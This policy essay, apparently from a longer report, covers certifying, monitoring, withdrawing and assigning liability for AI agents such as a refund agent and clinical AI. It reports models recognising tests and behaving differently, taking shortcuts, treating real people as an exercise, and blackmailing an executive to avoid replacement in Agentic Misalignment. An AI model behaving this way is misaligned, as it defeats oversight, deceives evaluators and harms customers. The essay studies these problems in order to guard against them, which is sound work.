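Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. A full account of how an agent decides would show an examiner whether it treats customers and tests alike, but no such account is available. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* reported that Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to understand neural networks fully to work likely to improve safety within about six to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

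The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses such tools in monitors for its deployed models, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. Lindsey argues that the need for them is growing because models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. An examiner therefore can't certify an agent on internal evidence today, and the companies' own researchers don't suggest that one can.

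The tools can still reveal things that behaviour does not. Anthropic used internal readouts to check whether Mythos 5.2 was aware of being tested during automated audits. According to cheema, the readouts linked a concrete choice by the model to its treating the situation as a test in 43% of the transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A manager would need that estimate to correct a test score.

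To estimate whether a model's behaviour in a test predicts its behaviour at work, researchers can weaken the internal signal associated with being in a test and see whether the model behaves differently. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which adjusting such signals changed behaviour relevant to safety. This experiment is more informative than reading the signal because it shows how the signal affects behaviour. However, the adjustment may disturb other parts of the model and cause a change unrelated to tests.

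Only the supplier, or someone it gives access to, can run these experiments on a closed model, so the shop would have to take the supplier's word for the result, as Utah did with much of Doctronic's evidence.

An imperfect internal tool is more useful for stopping a promotion than for justifying one. Suppose a tool detects 70% of agents with a hidden flaw and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If the manager starts with a 10% suspicion that the agent is flawed, an alarm raises it to 44%, which is a good reason to stop and investigate. With no alarm, the suspicion falls only to about 4%, which is still too high to promote an agent that will decide a million claims without the other evidence.

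### Making the test more like the job

The manager can make tests harder for the agent to recognize by putting prepared claims into the live queue at random times, with the software set to block any payment on them. The manager uses the same method to check whether the clerk is still reading drafts. The prepared claims should have ordinary order numbers, spelling mistakes and irrelevant complaints about the courier, because an agent could otherwise learn to identify test claims by their full sentences.

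Before using prepared claims in a test, the manager can check how realistic they are by having a separate copy of the agent sort 100 of them from 100 real ones. If the copy gets about 100 of the 200 right, it probably can't tell them apart, unless it is concealing what it can recognise. If it gets 180 right, the prepared claims are too easy to spot and the test needs revising. An experienced clerk can try the same exercise and say which details looked wrong.

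Replaying old claims is another way to get realistic material, but a replayed conversation contains the previous agent's replies. Li and colleagues found that every judging model rated transcripts from some companies' models as more test-like than others. Replacing the last few messages with new ones did not remove the difference. Replays therefore work best for claims that consist of one message and a receipt.

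Realistic tests also carry risks. AISI's exercise was realistic partly because the model had internet access, and real people were affected. AISI has since stopped giving models that access as standard in its cyber tests. This was clearly the right decision, but a closed environment may be easier to recognise as a test. Examiners can safely allow less realism when they are testing more dangerous behaviour.

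Fable 5.2 took fewer shortcuts when it read that it was in a benchmark. Permanently including that statement in the agent's instructions could help for a while, but the agent would have good reason to doubt it when it appeared above every ordinary claim. If the agent believed it, the result might be worse. Mythos 5 treated real people as part of an exercise, and a refund agent that thinks its customers are imaginary has less reason to care whether they get their money. It would be better for the manager to tell the agent the truth, which is that some claims are tests, most are not, and it can't assume any particular customer is imaginary.

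Records from actual work provide the best check on test results. If the agent makes five errors in 1,000 test claims, and a specialist who investigates 1,000 random real claims finds 20 errors, the difference is too large to put down to chance. The manager can conclude that the test was too easy without knowing whether the agent recognised the test or whether the test left out the difficult claims. The manager should then use the 2% error rate from real work to set the agent's tier.

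Over several updates, these comparisons would also show how far to trust the test. Researchers needed both exam scores and hospital records for thousands of doctors to show that the scores predict deaths among their patients. Suppliers could collect the equivalent data for agents much faster by publishing each version's test results next to its audited error rate at work. For harms too rare to appear in those records, the examiner would still have to rely on technical barriers and whatever the internal tools can detect, even after many good comparisons.

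## Withdrawal of permission and responsibility for harm

If audits of the refund agent's real work go badly enough, the manager has to take it off the job. This prevents further mistakes. The threat of removal might make a resident more careful, but it won't make the agent more careful, so it has to matter to a person or company that can improve the agent.

### What the worker loses

A police dog that can no longer pass its test usually retires, often to its handler's home. The dog doesn't know it has lost a certificate and can't have worried about losing it. A resident who loses the committee's trust may go back to closer supervision, repeat part of the training or leave the programme after years of study. If the state revokes an electrician's licence, the electrician can no longer legally earn a living from that work.

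How well a penalty deters depends on its size and on the chance of detection. For someone who cares only about money, it works if

penalty > gain from the shortcut ÷ chance of detection.

Suppose an electrician could save $500 by skipping a safety test, and inspectors catch 2% of those who do. The penalty has to exceed $25,000 to deter the electrician. Losing a licence usually costs more than that, so the threat is strong even though inspectors catch few people.

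A supplier of AI agents can gain much more from a shortcut than an electrician can, because the supplier repeats it on every claim. A fine that would ruin an electrician might therefore be a minor expense for the supplier. If skipping a fraud check saves 50 cents a claim, the supplier saves $500,000 on a million claims. With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed $2.5 million to make the shortcut unprofitable on average.

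In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from a digital identity industry group, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues ask whether anyone can fire an AI agent and whether it would care. They expect a company whose agents often get "fired" to try to improve them, but note that such efforts have had only modest success.

Some models act as if replacement matters to them. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put models from several companies in a fictional office where they learned that an executive planned to replace them. Some tried to blackmail the executive. The scenarios were contrived and the models are now old, but the result is still a reason to doubt that threatening an agent would make it more careful.

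### Who answers instead

When a police dog bites the wrong person, the victim can sue the officer or the city. If a service dog damages a hotel room, the hotel can charge the dog's owner as it would any other guest. If a medical resident harms a patient, the patient can generally sue the hospital, and also the supervising doctor if the supervision was poor. An employer is liable for an apprentice's mistakes at work. The resident or apprentice may be liable too, but the injured person can also sue someone who had more control over the work and is more likely to have insurance.

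A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay just over 800 Canadian dollars. If the refund agent promised a customer money, a court might well hold the shop liable too.

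Kate Darling, a researcher in robot ethics, argues in *The New Breed* (2021) that animals are a better guide than humans for assigning responsibility for robots. People have worked for thousands of years with animals that act on their own and sometimes cause harm that nobody intended. Legal responsibility for that harm has mostly depended on what the owner or handler should have done. Comparing robots with humans makes it tempting to blame the robot, which would too easily excuse the people who built and used it.

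Responsibility for harm can also depend on what the owner knew, as it does in some old rules about animals. In the Book of Exodus, the owner of an ox that gores someone to death is guilty only if the ox had gored before and people had warned him. Some American states still treat dog bites similarly. This rule would be stricter for copied software than for dogs, which each have their own history. Once a shop reports that one copy of an agent has paid a forged receipt, the supplier has been warned about every copy.

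Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argue in *Why robots should not be treated like animals* (2018) that the analogy is misleading about liability because people design robots. A dog's owner and trainer have much more influence over what it does than its breeder has. With the refund agent, the supplier may change the model overnight, while the shop can edit only the instructions. If the law placed liability mainly on the owner, the shop could have to pay for a flaw it could neither see nor fix.

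That is a good reason to hold suppliers liable as well as owners, but it is compatible with Darling's main point that people have to be responsible for what the machine does. The animal analogy is less useful for promises, because animals can't make them. The law on employees who exceed their instructions is a closer fit for an AI agent that offers a customer $200.

### The American Medical Association's answer: divide responsibility by control

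On 13 October 2026, the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, published a framework for AI agents that take on clinical functions. It followed this with a brief on liability on 29 October. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) quotes both. Under the framework, an AI agent would have to produce evidence before it gets any clinical authority, and keep performing well to hold on to it. The framework uses the word "licensure", but a footnote defines this as authorization to work in a defined clinical capacity, not a licence to practise medicine.

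The brief divides liability according to each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or reduce the harm. Suppose an AI system renews a blood thinner for a patient with a bleeding ulcer. The developer would be mainly responsible if the system ignored a symptom the patient had reported, and the hospital would be if it had removed the question about bleeding. A physician who had seen the answer and approved the renewal anyway would share responsibility, but one who had no chance to review the case would not.

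The AMA's case is partly about fairness to doctors. In Medical Economics, an AMA lawyer says that whoever can best manage the risk of poor AI performance should be liable for it, but that the prevailing view makes a physician who uses AI responsible for the outcome. Law360 reports that Jesse Ehrenfeld, then the AMA's president, objected to federal rules that he believed left the clinician solely liable when an algorithm discriminates against a patient. The AMA also has a broader reason for keeping AI's role narrow. In an earlier framework, described in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the AMA insists that doctors remain central to care.

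Dividing liability according to what each party controls gives each one a reason to fix the problems it can. It also suits doctors, whose liability the AMA has long wanted to limit. But an injured patient has to find out which party was at fault, and the developer and hospital hold most of the evidence. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a presentation on malpractice risk, lists the division of causal responsibility among developer, clinicians, hospital and patient as one factor in whether a patient gets redress. It advises buyers to negotiate indemnification, a promise by the developer to cover their losses, and to check that the developer has enough insurance to keep that promise.

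The AMA's position isn't entirely settled either. The AMA says its delegates have adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. That policy is hard to reconcile with a framework for AI that takes over clinical functions.

### The Cicero Institute's answer: license the company

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wrote *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) as a model law for American states. Under the act, a state would license the company that runs a clinical AI service as a new type of healthcare provider. The company would owe patients the same duties as any other provider, and patients could sue it.

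The institute argues that people will use medical AI whether or not the law allows it, often through unregulated consumer apps, and that delay harms patients because rural hospitals are closing and specialists are scarce. A licensed company would have to carry malpractice insurance, so an injured patient would have one obvious party to sue and some assurance of payment, which is a real advantage over divided liability.

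As is familiar from staged certification, every new company would normally start with a provisional licence for at least two years, although it could apply for a full one sooner. During that time, the state could limit the company's patients, locations and kinds of work, or require physicians to review its decisions. To get a full licence, the company would have to perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider.

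The act also gives state officials 30 days to check that an application is complete and another 90 to decide, or 120 if the project needs a full ethics review. If they miss the deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional licence once it swears that it meets the insurance, safety and reporting requirements. The provisional licence lasts 90 days or until the state decides, whichever comes first.

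The deadline is meant to stop officials from blocking a company by never answering. But a service that sees 1,000 patients a day could see 90,000 in 90 days before anyone has judged its evidence. The state can impose limits during that time, but an office too busy to decide on the application may not have time to write them.

Other provisions would weaken the staging even when officials meet their deadlines. Limits on location and patient numbers wouldn't apply to patients with certain needs, such as several chronic conditions or a home in an area short of doctors, if they consent and a physician refers them or attests to the need. These patients may have the most to gain, but some are also the most likely to be harmed by a mistake. Requirements for physician review and limits on the kinds of work allowed would still apply.

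A new general rule or benchmark that materially restricts these companies would need six votes on a nine-member advisory board, so four members could block it. The head of the licensing division could still suspend a single company, for example because its results had worsened, but the company could contest the decision in court.

The act caps damages for pain and other non-economic harm during the provisional period, unless the company was grossly negligent or worse. Its example of adequate insurance is $1 million per incident and $3 million in total. For a service with a million patient encounters, the total works out to $3 per encounter. The August version does require the insurance to reflect the number of encounters, a requirement missing from an earlier version, the Cicero Institute's *The AI Medical Services Act*.

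*Nonalgorithmic* raises the objection that a physician's licence binds a person whom others can question and discipline. Under the model act, software makes the decision. The company must name a physician as medical director, but that physician is not automatically liable for the decision. The threat of losing its licence can still deter a company, but only if the penalties match what it gains from carelessness. The minimum bond of $50,000 would not match those gains for a large service.

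A state could combine the two approaches by authorizing each function separately, as the AMA wants, and requiring one insured company to compensate the patient promptly. The company could then recover its costs from the developer or hospital if either was at fault. The patient would not have to work out how the software failed, and each party would still have a reason to prevent the failures within its control.

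Nonalgorithmic reports that legislators introduced earlier versions of the Cicero act in Idaho and Iowa in 2026 and that neither passed. ALEC, an organisation of state legislators that circulates model laws, has since posted the act as a draft (*Clinical AI Services Act*).

### How to withdraw software

Taking one dog off duty is simple. Suppose instead that the refund agent runs in 400 shops, and one shop finds that the agent has been paying refunds on forged receipts.

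The agent needs its own permission, so that the shop can identify its actions and revoke its access separately. If it uses the clerk's account, the payment log may show only that someone used that account. Bucci and colleagues compare this to a club member who lends a friend a secret entry code. Nobody can tell which of them came in, and the club can't shut out the friend without shutting out the member.

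An identifier should also lead to the right configuration and owner. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (*IDs for AI Systems*, 2024) propose identifiers for individual instances of a system, such as one chat session, linked to information that people dealing with the system can look up. For the refund agent, this information could include the model version, the shop, the supplier and any past incidents.

The Cicero act would make companies keep a record of every version of their system for two years, so that investigators could replay a decision. But the August version of the act exempts parts the company can't access, such as another firm's language model. An investigator could then replay the company's instructions but couldn't be sure of using the same model.

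The supplier needs a register of every deployment so that it can find all copies of the agent. It also needs to know whether agents have passed on their permissions, since the refund agent may have asked a second agent to check a receipt. Bucci and colleagues recommend recording each time an agent passes on permissions, so that an investigator can trace a bad payment back from one party to the next. Each party can then revoke the permission it gave.

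The safest way to stop an agent is to cancel its access to the payment system, because this works whether or not the agent follows instructions. It also works on a copy of a downloadable model that the developer can't recall. The shop also has to cancel queued payments. Permissions that expire after a day would limit the damage from any copy missing from the register.

Withdrawing an agent's permission may not keep it from returning, because, as Bucci and colleagues point out, a malicious owner can start a new agent that behaves the same way. American officials have had this problem with trucking companies. In 2012, the US Government Accountability Office found 1,136 new applicants in a single year that showed signs of being an old company under a new name. Of the applicants with such signs, 18% were later involved in severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new applicants. A register of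 agents should therefore record who owns and operates each one, and new applications should list earlier withdrawals. Testing a new agent on the claims that the old one got wrong would provide another check.

**People who relied on the agent still need service after it stops.** The shop needs enough clerks to take over. In medicine, stopping can itself be dangerous. If an AI system renews prescriptions for 10,000 patients every 90 days, about 111 patients need a renewal each day. At ten minutes each, those renewals would take a physician more than 18 hours. The Cicero act requires a wind-down plan, including the transfer of patients' records within 72 hours, but it doesn't require the plan to name a clinician who will take over.

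### One deployment or every copy

The supplier has to decide what to do with the other 399 shops while it investigates. If the cause is one shop's instructions, the rest are safe, but if it is the model, all of them may be paying forged receipts. Let *q* be the chance that the other shops have the flaw, *H* the daily loss at each shop if they do, and *C* the daily cost of replacing the agent at each shop. Suspending every copy is worthwhile if

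*qH* > *C*, or *q* > *C*/*H*.

Suppose the flaw would cost each shop $5,000 a day and extra clerks would cost $300 a day. The supplier should suspend every copy if it thinks the chance that they share the flaw is more than 6%. At a 10% chance, leaving the other shops' agents running during a three-day investigation would cost about $600,000 on average, and suspending them would cost about $360,000. If the flaw would cost a shop only $200 a day, replacing the agent with clerks would cost more than the fraud.

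A narrower suspension is often better. If the forged receipts appear only in damage claims, which are a fifth of the total, clerks could take over just those for about $60 a day at each shop. At that cost, the supplier should do this at every shop if the chance of a shared flaw is above 1.2%. California similarly suspended Cruise's driverless permits but still let the company test with a safety driver.

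A temporary suspension can be based on weak evidence because the supplier can reverse it, just as an automatic demotion needs no one's approval. Permanent withdrawal should require stronger evidence and give the supplier a chance to respond, since a rival or an angry customer could report a failure that never happened. But the supplier should not be able to keep every copy running while it contests the withdrawal.

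### Who pays the examiner

Certification depends on examiners who are willing to report bad results. After *Florida v. Harris*, an American court may rely on a dog's certificate without knowing much about how strict the test was. An examiner whom the supplier chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because a strict one may not be hired again.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the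 standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. All of these changes would be possible for AI agents. Suppliers could pay into a fund, an independent body could assign the examiners, and a second examiner could repeat a sample of the tests. Examiners would also need access to failed cases and the right to publish results without the supplier's permission. In Utah, by contrast, Doctronic's own physicians supplied the agreement rates that could help it win promotion.

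Private certificates and insurance for AI existed by 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, offers a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, along with audits and insurance. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy through the Lloyd's insurance market that can pay out if an AI system's performance falls below its initial level. Its example was a chatbot whose accuracy had fallen from 95% to 85%. Baker Donelson notes that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published joint guidance on responsible use of AI in September 2025. That guidance is for healthcare organisations and does not certify individual agents.

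An insurer has a stronger reason to be strict than an ordinary auditor, because it pays when it is wrong. If it charges $20,000 for a policy that would pay $1 million after a serious failure, it loses money on average when the chance of that failure is above 2%. But the policy limit caps its loss. If a flaw cost the 400 shops $6 million, the insurer would pay $1 million and have no financial reason to care about the other $5 million. An insurer that also sells certificates may be tempted to pass more customers, at least until claims arrive.

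### Approval by the federal government

American companies do not need general federal approval to release an AI model. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* describes an executive order that lets the government examine highly advanced models before release, but only if the developer volunteers. It also describes a June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, under which outside auditors would check that developers follow their plans for preventing catastrophes, which is different from giving them permission to release a model.

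Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three later proposals in Congress. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest on blocking models by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced one. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. As of 4 December 2026, none was law.

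The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system prescribe drugs if the state allowed it and the FDA had approved or cleared the system. The bill has not become law.

Approving a model would not show whether an agent built on it is ready for a particular job. Even if the government found that a model was unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, the refund agent could still pay every refund claimed with a forged receipt.
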